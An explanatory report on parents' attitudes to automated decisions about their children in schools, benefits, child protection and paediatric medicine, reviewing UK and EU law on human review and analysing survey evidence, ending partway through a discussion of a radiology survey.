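# Parents' attitudes to automated decisions about their children and their demands for human review

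## What automated decisions about children are and what parents ask for

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines from data. Schools, hospitals, benefit offices and child protection services use such software to make decisions about children and their families, and researchers in several countries have asked parents what they think of it. Much of the argument is about whether a person should decide instead of the software, check its output, or hear complaints afterwards.

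The Dutch tax authority used one such system to look for benefit fraud by parents. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, algorithms picked out parents with dual nationality as fraud risks, and a missing signature could be enough for a finding of fraud. These parents lost the benefit, often without knowing why, and could not appeal because the tax authority refused to give its evidence or reasoning. Review by a tax official would not have helped them much unless the official could also tell them the reason and restore the money.

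### The decisions

The most familiar case is grading, where software marks an essay or a test, or a statistical model computes the grade for an exam that pupils did not sit, as happened in England in 2020. In school placement, an algorithm assigns all the children together, using families' preferences and schools' priority rules. Because places are scarce, correcting one child's placement can take a place away from another child. Behaviour alert software monitors attendance records, messages or camera images and notifies staff when it detects a pattern that might mean truancy, bullying or self-harm.

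In child protection, the usual tool is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that scores the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as later harm to a child. It often depends on data linkage, which joins different services' records on the same family. Benefit offices use software to work out what a family should get and to choose claims for fraud checks. In hospitals, image-reading software marks a suspected fracture, or a shadow on a child's lung, for a doctor to look at.

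The most important legal distinction is between solely automated decisions, in which no person takes a meaningful part, and decision support, which gives a score, flag or draft to a person who then decides. A benefit calculation can be completed without anyone looking at the family's case, whereas a radiologist normally checks a scan. But the same product can be used either way. Essay-marking software is decision support if the teacher reads every essay and changes the scores she disagrees with, though its scores are very close to solely automated decisions if she just copies them into the register. People tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. The parent sees a mark in either case and can't tell which kind of decision produced it.

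Parents often do not know that software took part in a decision about their child. Redden notes in *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice* that people often learn about such a system only after something has gone wrong or a controversy has become public. On the same University of Southampton research blog, Gillies, Edwards and Gorin report that their project sent Freedom of Information requests to 220 UK local authorities, asking how they link and analyse data on families. The 149 English councils in the government's "Troubled Families" programme had to link datasets to claim their payments from it, yet only 76 said they used data analytics. Many of the others turned out to have systems with predictive capacity. Part of the gap arose because some councils preferred to call the work "data matching", and a parent who asked would presumably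 have got the same answer.

### The demands

Suppose a school scores essays by software and sorts children into reading groups by the score, and a mother thinks her son is in the wrong group. She says that she wants a human involved. She could mean any of these:

- A human-only decision. The school stops using the software for this purpose and the teacher marks the essays, for every child and not just for hers.
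- A check before the decision takes effect. The software scores the essay, but the teacher reads it and can change the score before the school forms the groups.
- An appeal afterwards. The boy joins the group, and the school looks again if his mother makes a formal request. This is cheap for the school because most parents will not ask.
- An explanation of what the software measured and how that led to the group. It changes nothing by itself, but without it the appeal is guesswork.
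- Consent. The school asks her before it runs the essay through the software, which means little unless a child whose parent refuses can get a mark some other way.
- An error-tolerant process, in which a wrong score does little damage because the school expects some scores to be wrong.

Human review here means a check by a person who can change the outcome, whether a teacher beforehand or someone taking a second look after a complaint. Surveys tend to combine several of these demands. A parent who wants the software removed and one who would accept a complaints form can both agree that "a human should be involved", and the resulting percentage does not distinguish between them.

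"Error-tolerant process" is a descriptive label, not a legal category. In such a process, a decision to stop a benefit, for example, is provisional at first. The office writes to the family that it intends to stop the payment and keeps paying while they reply. It imposes no debt, fine or fraud marker until a person has checked the case. A parent who forgot to sign a form can correct the mistake by signing it, without having to answer an accusation. Both the office and the family must meet deadlines. If the office was wrong, it repays what the family lost without requiring a new claim.

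Whether a decision can be treated as provisional until a person checks it depends on what is being decided. A school can keep a reading group provisional for half a term and lose almost nothing. A university place is harder, because the course starts whether or not anyone has re-marked the exam. In child protection, the delay may cause harm. If a high risk score is right, waiting two weeks for a check leaves a child with a dangerous adult. If the score is a false positive, meaning that it flags a danger that isn't there, acting at once puts an innocent family under investigation. No procedure can guard equally against both errors, so somebody has to choose which one to make more often.

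### What is particular to children

Unlike an adult who disputes a refused loan, a parent who disputes a decision about a child speaks for someone else, who may have their own view. Evidence of what parents want therefore doesn't establish what children want. Gorin, Edwards and Gillies studied parents, but they point out that Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires adults to hear and consider children's views on matters that affect them. They also cite the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK body that oversees official statistics, which wants producers of statistics to ask children directly rather than use adults as proxies.

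A parent's interests can also differ from the child's. A fifteen-year-old may not want her parents to know that her school's software flagged her messages. A father who neglects his son has a reason to refuse data linkage that the son does not share, and he could block it if every parent had a veto.

Records made in childhood can matter for a long time, which is one reason they should be easy to correct. A behaviour flag from primary school, if nobody removes it, can still be in the file that a secondary school opens years later. When the UK government consulted on data protection changes in 2021, the researchers Sonia Livingstone and Kruakae Pothong argued against letting organisations charge families for copies of their data. As Gorin, Edwards and Gillies summarise the argument, charges would make it harder for families to correct inaccurate information, which could affect the child in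 the short and long term.

In child protection and family benefits, the parent is also being judged. A mother who asks for a human to check her child's X-ray is acting only for the child, but when she asks for a human to check a score that rates the risk in her own home, she is also defending herself. Her self-interest doesn't make the second request less legitimate, but it does mean that parents' answers about the two systems measure slightly different things.

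### The law at the end of 2026

The main provision in the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated ..." that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision when it is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person gives explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least provide human intervention on request, hear the person's side and let them challenge the decision.

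A benefit office or an exam authority will more likely rely on a law. The person's protection then depends on the safeguards in that law, which may not include human intervention. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, states only that suitable measures "may include" it. Parents dealing with the state therefore have a less certain right to human intervention than a bank's customers do.

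Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention children, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says that the kind of automated decision the article covers should not concern a child. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital is not binding on its own. A parent can therefore cite Recital 71 in a complaint but can't treat it as a ban.

Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so its rights no longer apply if an official takes a real part in the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that a token review does not count as taking part. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to Rijo, the court held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly"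 on it. The same reasoning might apply to a child protection score that social workers nearly always follow, but the case was about credit, and a family would have to go to court to establish that it does. In February 2025 the court also ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any claim of trade secrecy to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

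Article 22 may change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) reads the European Commission's proposal as moving the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early Council draft appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so the existing article remained in force.

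On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it informs the person, lets them make representations, provides human intervention when they ask for it, and lets them contest the outcome. Tighter conditions apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which would cover much of what hospitals and social workers hold on a child.

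ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the award of grades and the assessment of benefits as examples of decisions that can be significant. It also warns that a decision with little effect on most people may have a significant effect on a child. Its test for meaningful human involvement is fairly demanding. Before the decision applies, a person must review the case, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. This must happen in every case, because spot checks leave some cases unreviewed. The ICO's example is a manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. A head of year who reviewed a behaviour log before warning a pupil would presumably also pass. Software that only applies a rule a person set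 in advance does not make a "decision" in this sense, so a placement program that simply ranks applicants by distance from the school might fall outside the rules.

The companion page, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision, from human intervention, which the person requests afterwards. The organisation must act on a request within one month, or up to three if the case is complex. That delay is tolerable when the decision is about a child's reading group, but it may make the review useless to a child whose school place depends on it. None of the four safeguards suspends the decision in the meantime or requires repayment, so the law provides explanation and appeal, which are only part of an error-tolerant process.

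A parent also loses these rights if a person took a meaningful part in the decision. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes two legal roles for human review. Such review determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a duty owed to the person affected if the decision is. Meaningful review before a decision therefore removes the statutory right to review afterwards. Parents can still use ordinary appeals, such as benefit tribunals, but these do not oblige anyone to explain the software. Before the 2025 Act, JUSTICE found this gap at the Department for Work and Pensions. The department took no solely automated decisions, so the enhanced rules did not apply, however much its staff relied on automation.

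An organisation may also be wrong about whether its decisions are solely automated. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator's study of recruitment found that many employers were probably taking solely automated decisions, and that several did not realise or acknowledge it, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The study looked at employers, but it is hard to see why schools would be better at this. The ICO had promised a final version of its guidance for the summer, but on 13 November 2026 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code with a compulsory part on children's data should follow in 2027.

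The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone complains, and it classes some uses of AI as high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists systems that decide admission or assign people to schools, and the Commission also gives the example of AI grading of tests and exams that count. A program that only sorts applications into categories and flags duplicates can stay outside the high-risk class. According to the law firm Freshfields' reading of the draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a system stays in the class even if a human is nominally involved. Here the AI Act covers decision support that falls outside Article 22.

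Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, monitor them, and override or stop them. It does not entitle a parent to have a person decide her child's case again. The closest thing to an individual remedy in the 2024 text is Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

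The high-risk duties have not begun, either. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those products include medical devices in the 2024 text. If software marks a child's exam in the summer of 2027, the Act's oversight duty will not yet apply to it.

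## Representative surveys of parents and the public

A representative survey estimates how many people in a population hold a view by asking a small share of them. The best ones use a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a known population and can therefore calculate the margin of error. With 850 people, that margin is between three and four percentage points in either direction. Several British surveys cover automated decisions or the data used to make them, but most question adults in general and only a few question parents.

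### What parents think of joining family records

Edwards, Gillies and Gorin (2021), in *Data linkage for early intervention in the UK*, reported what 843 parents of children under 16 thought about public services linking records on families. NatCen, a British social research organisation, surveyed the parents online or by telephone. It recruits its panel from the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample, and weights the answers to adjust for non-response.

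The purpose of joining the records is early intervention, in which a council or another service offers help to a family, or steps in, before a problem has become serious. Edwards, Gillies and Gorin (2023), in *Mixed Method Investigation of Parental Social Licence for Operational Data Linkage*, describe how software picks the families. An algorithm starts from the characteristics of families whose children had poor outcomes. It looks for those characteristics in the linked records of all families, and services can then approach the ones that match. (The same project included group discussions and interviews with parents.)

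NatCen did not assume that parents were familiar with administrative records or their uses, so its questionnaire began by describing the records and later gave short examples, such as a council that wants to support parenting skills and a social worker who has to judge whether a family needs further investigation. These explanations were needed, because although 72% of the parents knew that public bodies collect and store such records digitally, only 53% knew that a service can join records from different sources to find out more about a family.

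More than 80% of parents accepted joining records to identify families that might need support, whether or not the families had asked for it. Similar majorities accepted it to save money by preventing problems, to target services efficiently, and to find children at risk of abuse so that the abuse could be prevented. This approval is unsurprising, because Edwards and colleagues took these reasons from material by governments, data companies, charities and the media, and each reason describes the system working as its promoters hope, with no mention of false positives. Parents who want services to find children at risk of abuse have not necessarily agreed to an investigation of their own family because of a wrong score.

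Support fell to around half when NatCen asked whether parents trusted particular services to join records and identify families. Children's social work teams and early years services just reached 50%, while council education services, the police and immigration services fell below it. Parents liked commercial involvement even less, and 55% found it unacceptable for services to outsource this algorithmic targeting to companies. The same people answered all these questions, so the drop from over 80% to about 50% must come from what the questions described rather than from a difference between samples.

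81% of parents agreed that the government should publicise that it joins families' records and how it uses them, and 60% said that parents need to be asked for permission first. Since 80% accepted each purpose, at least 40% must have accepted it and still thought that parents need to be asked. Edwards and colleagues do not report whether these parents would let a family refuse a check for abuse, where a right to refuse does the most damage.

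The published results also contain nothing on human review. Parents judged whether services may link the records at all, a step that comes before any decision about a particular family.

Some groups of parents were much more suspicious than others. The table gives the shares that Edwards and colleagues report for four groups, along with each group's approximate size, calculated from its percentage of the sample.

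| Group | Approximate number | Doubt that joined records are factual and unbiased | Expect discrimination against some families | Expect some families to avoid services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black parents | 42 | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Lone parents | 93 | 63% | 52% | 52% |
| Parents aged 18 to 29 | 101 | 57% | 60% | not reported |
| Households of five or more | 202 | 62% | not reported | 54% |

These are small groups, as Edwards and colleagues warn. With 42 people, chance alone can move a result by about 15 points in either direction, and with 93 people by about 10. Services should ask permission according to 66% of Black parents and of lone parents, against 60% of all parents, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only 28% of Black parents trusted the police and criminal justice services to join records for this purpose, and 24% trusted immigration services. Both figures stay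 below half even with a margin of 14 points. The count of Black parents assumes that the article's "5%" refers to the whole sample, but it could also mean 5% of the minority ethnic parents, which would be about eight people.

The survey appeared in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, so parents may answer differently now.

### Social licence and the trouble with averages

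Edwards and colleagues use the survey to ask whether these practices have a social licence, meaning that the public accepts them as legitimate and not merely legal. The term comes partly from mining, where a company can hold every permit it needs and still face local opposition. It also draws on the sociologist Everett Hughes, who argued in the 1950s that society permits professions to do things that would otherwise break its norms. Edwards and colleagues give the British example of care.data, a plan to share patients' medical records for purposes beyond their own treatment. Critics argued that the plan had legal authority but no social licence, because the public was poorly informed about it, saw little evidence of a public benefit, and expected family doctors to keep records confidential.

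To measure social licence, the researchers set a threshold for consensus, reasoning that it must be more than a simple majority and should depend on how many answers people could choose from. They set it at one and a half times the share each answer would get in an even split, which is 75% for two options and 50% for three.

The rule is consistent, but it sets a low bar for the questions that matter most here. Social work teams pass it because about half of parents trust them, though the other half either distrust them or would not commit themselves. Most people would not call that a consensus. The rule also counts the 55% who objected to commercial companies as a consensus against them, which seems generous too.

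Edwards and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to treating the national figure as public approval. Black parents make up about 5% of the sample. If 50% of other parents and 28% of Black parents trust the police with linked records, the overall figure is 49%, only one point lower than if Black parents trusted the police as much as everyone else. Yet the researchers argue that services are more likely to single out marginalised families, because those families already appear more often in social security, social care and criminal justice records. The average gives parents in these families no more weight than parents whom the software will probably never flag.

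This is a good reason to distrust the average, but it doesn't settle whose refusal should count. The article's abstract lists parents in larger households among those who grant less social licence, but its text reports that they trusted services to link data more than the sample as a whole did, despite their doubts about accuracy. Parents' refusals also don't always serve the children whom early intervention is meant to protect, so a lack of social licence is more useful as a sign that something is wrong than as a rule for deciding.

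Sources also disagree about the remedy. Governments tend to propose transparency because they expect people to trust a practice once they understand it. Edwards and colleagues expect publicity about the benefits to reassure better-off parents, who are mostly in favour already, and to drive others further away from services. They would rather let parents help set the limits, and they ask whether governments should use the technique at all, given how poorly statistical models have predicted the life outcomes of individual children. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* is more hopeful. It interprets British surveys as evidence that comfort with AI depends on safeguards, including explanations and human oversight, and concludes that politicians can do a lot to persuade people. The two positions are partly compatible, because safeguards, unlike publicity, change what happens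 to families. But the evidence for safeguards is mostly people's predictions that they would feel more comfortable.

### Appeals, explanations and decisions by AI

Much of that evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In autumn 2024 they invited 5,650 members of NatCen's panel, and 3,513 adults took part. They oversampled people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and people from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the UK population.

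The researchers asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI. People could tick as many answers as they liked. The most common answers were laws and regulation (72%), procedures for appealing decisions made by AI (65%), and information on how an AI system had reached a decision (61%).

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute had asked a similar question in November 2022, when they surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). In that survey, 62% chose laws and regulations, and 59% chose "clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision", according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’*.

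The share choosing the appeal option rose from 59% to 65%. Chance alone would rarely produce a six-point gap between samples of that size, but the later sample also includes Northern Ireland and has a different mix of people. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls such comparisons indicative and not conclusive. In its summary of the 2025 answers, the institute refers to appealing AI decisions without mentioning a human. If the questionnaire also left out the human, the two figures measure slightly different demands, since another program could in principle decide an appeal.

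On a separate question, 63% of respondents said they were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. Among those on lower incomes, who are more likely to depend on benefits, the figure was 68%.

The researchers then asked whether people would give up some accuracy for an explanation. They told participants that AI systems often aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that nobody may be able to explain how a system reached its decision. Only 8% said that accuracy mattered more than an explanation. 62% wanted an explanation every time, which seems to include the 37% who thought that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. People aged 55 and over most often chose this human-only answer, while those aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy. Many parents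 of school-age children are between these ages, and the report does not separate parents from non-parents, so these figures do not show what those parents think.

Benefit assessment is the use in the survey closest to the decisions that families face. Only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. After respondents read about it, 47% thought it beneficial and 59% were concerned, up from 44% in the earlier wave. Concern was higher among Black people, at 71%.

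The most common worries about benefit assessment, at 60% each, were that staff would rely too much on the technology and that it would not account for individual circumstances. People with the first worry expect an official to be involved but suspect that the official will simply follow the computer. An appeal to another official who sees the same information would not obviously address that worry. At the same time, 39% thought that AI would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate, and 39% expected less human error, although only 23% thought it would be more accurate than an officer.

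Medical uses of AI draw the same mix of approval and concern, but approval is higher. Most respondents (86%) considered AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan beneficial, but 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily. More recently, *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) also found the public anxious and divided about how far AI should go in clinical settings.

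In the 2024 wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey, 91% of people who hardly use the internet considered it a risk that important decisions would be made without human input. This reflects their general wariness more than a particular demand for human review, because they gave nearly the same answer for every risk on the list, including 92% for hacked or stolen data and 88% for some people being left behind.

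### Marking and other uses in schools

England's Department for Education recruits a panel of parents by inviting a random sample from the national pupil database. This is a strong design for finding out what parents think, though parents who agree to join may differ from those who don't. In each of the two 2024 waves, reported in the department's *Parent, pupil and learner voice*, more than 2,200 parents rated how they felt about AI tools for different school tasks.

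| Use of AI | February 2024: positive / negative | December 2024: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers creating lessons and content | 45% / 26% | 41% / 21% |
| Homework support or tutoring | 43% / 29% | 36% / 30% |
| Careers support | 50% / 17% | 45% / 17% |
| Assessment, marking and feedback | 31% / 46% | 31% / 40% |
| The child's own school work | 31% / 39% | 29% / 38% |

In both waves, marking was the only task involving the school's staff that more parents disliked than liked. It is also the only one of these tasks in which the software judges the child. Unlike a poor lesson plan, which wastes an hour for the whole class but isn't recorded, a wrong mark goes on an individual pupil's record.

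The fall from 46% to 40% does not necessarily mean that parents are getting used to AI marking, because the positive share did not move and positive feelings about lesson planning, homework help and careers advice all fell. Differences in wording may explain part of this. The February question gave ChatGPT as its example, while in December the Department for Education defined generative AI as technology that produces text, images and other content. The department also changes its methods over time and warns that comparisons between school years are less reliable than those within one.

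Adults in general seem more hostile. Schools Week's *Public divided over AI use in schools* reports a 2025 YouGov poll of 2,221 adults for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which owns the exam board OCR. In the poll, 62% opposed teachers using AI for marking and 27% supported it, while 59% supported its use for administrative tasks such as lesson planning and 31% opposed it. Among women, 67% opposed AI marking of coursework, compared with 57% of men. YouGov recruits volunteers and adjusts the results to match the population, so its sample is not random, unlike the department's.

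Parents were less negative than the public about marking, at 40% compared with 62%, but the two polls are easier to compare if only people who took a side are counted. The department let parents answer "neither positive nor negative", and 24% did, while only 11% of YouGov's respondents took neither side. Among those who took a side, 56% of parents and 70% of adults were negative about marking. On lesson planning, 66% were in favour in both polls.

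The middle option therefore accounts for only some of the difference. One possible reason for the rest is that YouGov's question seems to have been about coursework, which can count towards a qualification, whereas the department's question also covered feedback. A parent may not mind software that comments on a draft. Parents may also differ from other adults, but establishing that would require asking both groups the same question in the same poll.

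Neither poll specified what the teacher does after the software has marked the work. Parents who wanted the same thing may have given opposite answers because some pictured a teacher checking every score and others pictured one accepting them all.

In the 2024 UK government survey, people chose between pairs of hypothetical data-sharing arrangements. Only big technology companies were less popular than schools as the organisation sharing identifiable data. People preferred the police, job centres and private healthcare providers. Most of the hostility to schools disappeared when the data was described as anonymous. The government attributes this to the sensitivity of children's data, a plausible explanation that it did not test. Anonymity is of little use for software that flags individual children, because someone eventually has to know who the child is.

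### How the question changes the answer

Survey questions about software that helps people make decisions sound very different from questions about software that makes the decisions itself. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026, and 79% were comfortable with the public sector using the data it collects to make better decisions and deliver services. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey a year earlier, 63% said they were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. A benefit office that runs claims through a model could describe its work in either way. The two questions differ in several respects, and the phrase "better decisions" tends to invite agreement, so the gap between the results does not measure the effect of any single word. But a council could cite the first survey in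 favour of its system, while a campaigner could cite the second against it.

The UK government reports that, in the 2023 wave of its survey series, people who chose between two applications of AI paid more attention to what each was for than to the risks and benefits listed with it. They were especially positive about using AI to detect cancer and to identify people who need financial support. Software that checks the same people's claims for fraud might use much the same data, but it would be unlikely to be as welcome.

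Some survey questions combine two ideas, which makes the answers hard to interpret. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports an Opinium poll for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 41% believed that AI is dangerous *and* should not be used in the public sector. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but useful has no clear way to answer that. In the same poll, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. A finding about human review also combines two ideas. According to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), the polling firm Public First concluded that British adults are quick to support AI when a human is "in the loop" and the use is clearly explained, so either condition could explain their support.

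The order of questions can also affect people's answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute says its questionnaire took people through eight uses of AI and asked them to pick their concerns about each from a list that included errors, over-reliance and, for police facial recognition, false accusations. People also picked benefits, but someone who has just thought about an innocent person being accused may be more likely to tick a box for appeals. It is impossible to say whether 65% would have ticked it without the earlier questions, because the institute did not ask a second group the appeal question first.

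None of these surveys randomly varied the wording on the points discussed here, so these conclusions are all inferences from comparing different questions. The government's data-sharing exercise is a partial exception, as it randomly assigned the features of each arrangement and gave half the participants anonymous data and half identifiable data.

### What people would give up for a human check

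In most of these questions, respondents can choose a safeguard without giving anything up. Someone who ticks "procedures for appealing" on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list can still tick the other items, and doesn't have to accept a longer wait for a decision or higher taxes. Since there is little reason not to tick it, it may be more surprising that about a third of people didn't than that the rest did.

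The government's data-sharing exercise came closer to a real choice because each arrangement was a package, so a person who liked the safeguard in one also had to accept the organisations that came with it. Safeguards accounted for 15% of the influence on people's choices, and the two organisations involved accounted for more than 70%.

That result weakens the case for safeguards less than it seems to. In this kind of exercise, a feature's influence depends on how much its options differ. The organisations ranged from the NHS, which people like, to big technology companies, which they don't. The safeguards were all meant to reassure people, so the best and worst of them may have differed little. The exercise was also about sharing data rather than making decisions, and participants could not refuse both packages.

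The Ada Lovelace Institute's question about accuracy and explanations also involved a trade-off, since people chose how much explanation they wanted "even if it reduces accuracy", but it didn't specify how much accuracy would be lost. A parent might accept one extra mistake in ten thousand benefit decisions in return for an explanation, but refuse if it were one in twenty. The answer options didn't let people make that distinction.

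None of the questions mentions delay or expense, the main drawbacks of human review. If an official must look at every benefit claim, some families will wait longer for their first payment. If a teacher must reread every essay that the software has marked, the school loses much of the time it hoped to save. A parent who wants a person to read every exam script might change her mind on learning that the results would come three weeks later, or she might accept the delay. Researchers could find out by using the government's method and stating the waiting time and cost of each arrangement along with its safeguard.

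## Questionnaires on artificial intelligence in children's medicine

Researchers have measured parents' attitudes to AI more carefully in medicine than in education, benefits or child protection, probably mainly because doctors normally need a parent's consent to treat a child. Hospitals therefore have to consider whether parents will accept a new tool, whereas a benefit office can run its software whatever parents think of it. Medical researchers also meet parents in waiting rooms every day, and many are used to testing a questionnaire before they rely on it.

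Sisk, Antes and colleagues (2020) note in *Parental Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence-Driven Precision Medicine Technologies in Pediatric Healthcare* that precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a child's genes, surroundings and way of life, needs data from very large numbers of children, and that developers can't get it if parents refuse. The researchers therefore built an attitude scale, a set of questions whose answers combine into one score, so that the result depends less on the wording of any single question. They collected the answers in April and May 2020, so the averages describe parents' attitudes at that time, but other researchers have continued to use and adapt the scale.

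### How Sisk and colleagues built their scale

The researchers interviewed seven experts, including bioethicists, health lawyers and physicians, and reviewed more than 300 articles. From these they listed nine things that might affect parents' openness to the new devices, such as privacy, transparency and cost, and wrote 57 items about them. Each item described one detail of the devices, such as whether they are better than the child's doctor at working out why the child is sick, and parents rated how important that detail was from 1 to 5. In 12 separate items, parents rated how open they were to letting computer programs do particular jobs, such as diagnosing a broken bone, predicting depression, choosing a diabetes treatment or advising on how to prevent asthma attacks.

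Before the survey, the researchers went through the draft item by item with 11 parents. They left out the term "artificial intelligence" because the experts thought people misunderstood it, and the parents preferred "computer programs" and "devices".

The next step, factor analysis, looks for groups of items that people answer alike. Suppose that parents who care who can see their child's records also tend to care whether a company can sell them, while neither answer says much about whether they care about the price. Factor analysis treats the first two answers as signs of one underlying concern, called a factor. In the simplest case, a parent's answer to an item is

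*x* = *λF* + *e*

where *F* is the strength of the parent's concern, *λ* is the item's loading (how closely it follows that concern), and *e* is everything else that affects the answer. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and nothing else in common, their answers should correlate at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software works backwards from the correlations to the loadings.

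Sisk and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 418 parents' answers. They dropped items that were not closely related to any factor, were related to more than one, or repeated other items. That left 34 items, although the numbers they give for the dropped items would leave 31. Because a pattern in one set of answers can arise by chance, they then tested the result on a new group of 386 parents, and dropped one more item.

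The remaining 33 items cover seven concerns. Parents rated quality and accuracy (4.3 out of 5), privacy (4.2) and shared decision making (4.1) as most important. Convenience (3.8), cost (3.7), the human element of care (3.5) and social justice (3.5) were less important to them.

Sisk and colleagues identified seven concerns, none of which is human review. "Shared decision making" means the parent's say in whether and how a doctor uses the technology, and "the human element" means the relationship between families and clinicians. A parent could score high on both and still not care whether a doctor checks the software's reading of an X-ray. Factor analysis can find only concerns covered by the questionnaire's items, and Sisk and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify only concerns within their original framework.

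To check reliability, the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale. If *k* items have an average correlation of *r* with each other, alpha is approximately

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The 12 openness items had an alpha of 0.92, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.49. Parents who were open to one use of the software therefore tended to be open to the others. But a high alpha can't show whether parents pictured a doctor checking the software's diagnosis, because those who did and those who didn't could both answer consistently.

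Parents' openness averaged 3.4 out of 5. They were more open to software that diagnoses (3.8) or gives advice (3.6) than to software that chooses treatment (3.2) or predicts risk (3.1). The low score for prediction is also relevant to child protection, where models make predictions too.

The researchers then used regression to test how each trait was related to openness, with the others held constant. Faith in technology and rating quality as important had the strongest links to openness, each with a coefficient of 0.23. Women were slightly less open than men. Parents who rated shared decision making highly were also less open, with a coefficient of −0.16, and Sisk and colleagues suggest that some parents fear losing their role in decisions about their child.

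This interpretation needs some caution because, on its own, the importance of shared decision making had practically no correlation with openness (−0.01). The negative link appears only after the regression adjusts for the other answers, presumably because parents who rate one concern as important tend to rate several that way. Even then, a parent who rated the importance of shared decision making one standard deviation higher would be only about 0.14 points less open on the five-point scale.

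The parents were also an unusual group. Sisk and colleagues recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each $3.65. Of these parents, 86% were white, 59% had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 3% had a child who had been in hospital during the past year.

Later researchers have tried the scale on other parents. *Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports a Turkish adaptation, tested online with 256 parents in autumn 2024. Berghea, Ionescu and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Healthcare*, used the scale as a starting point for a Romanian questionnaire. They note that an earlier team, which surveyed parents of children in hospital, had to change eight questions because of difficulties with interpretation. Some newer questionnaires do cover the division of work between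 people and software. *Evaluation of parents' attitudes and perceptions regarding the use of artificial intelligence*, a dental survey, includes items on collaboration between the practitioner and AI, which parents answer with "disagree", "undecided" or "agree".

### More accurate, but still in need of a check

The clearest questions about human review come from a British survey on medical imaging, *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* (Agarwal, Salami and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a questionnaire that others had developed with 155 radiology patients and revised it with a committee that included three parents and four young people. From June 2022 to May 2023, 146 adults completed the survey online. Only 58 said they were parents. The others included grandparents, aunts, uncles, carers and people who work with children.

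Of the 146, 64% thought that AI would be more accurate than doctors or nurses at finding problems on children's bone X-rays. Yet 66% would still prefer a doctor or nurse to check the scans "even if AI is better". The article calls this a strong preference, but the 66% includes both people who agreed and people who strongly agreed. For cancer scans, the figure was 79%.

Of the 146 respondents, 93 expected AI to be more accurate and 97 wanted a human check, so at least 44 (30%) must have given both answers.

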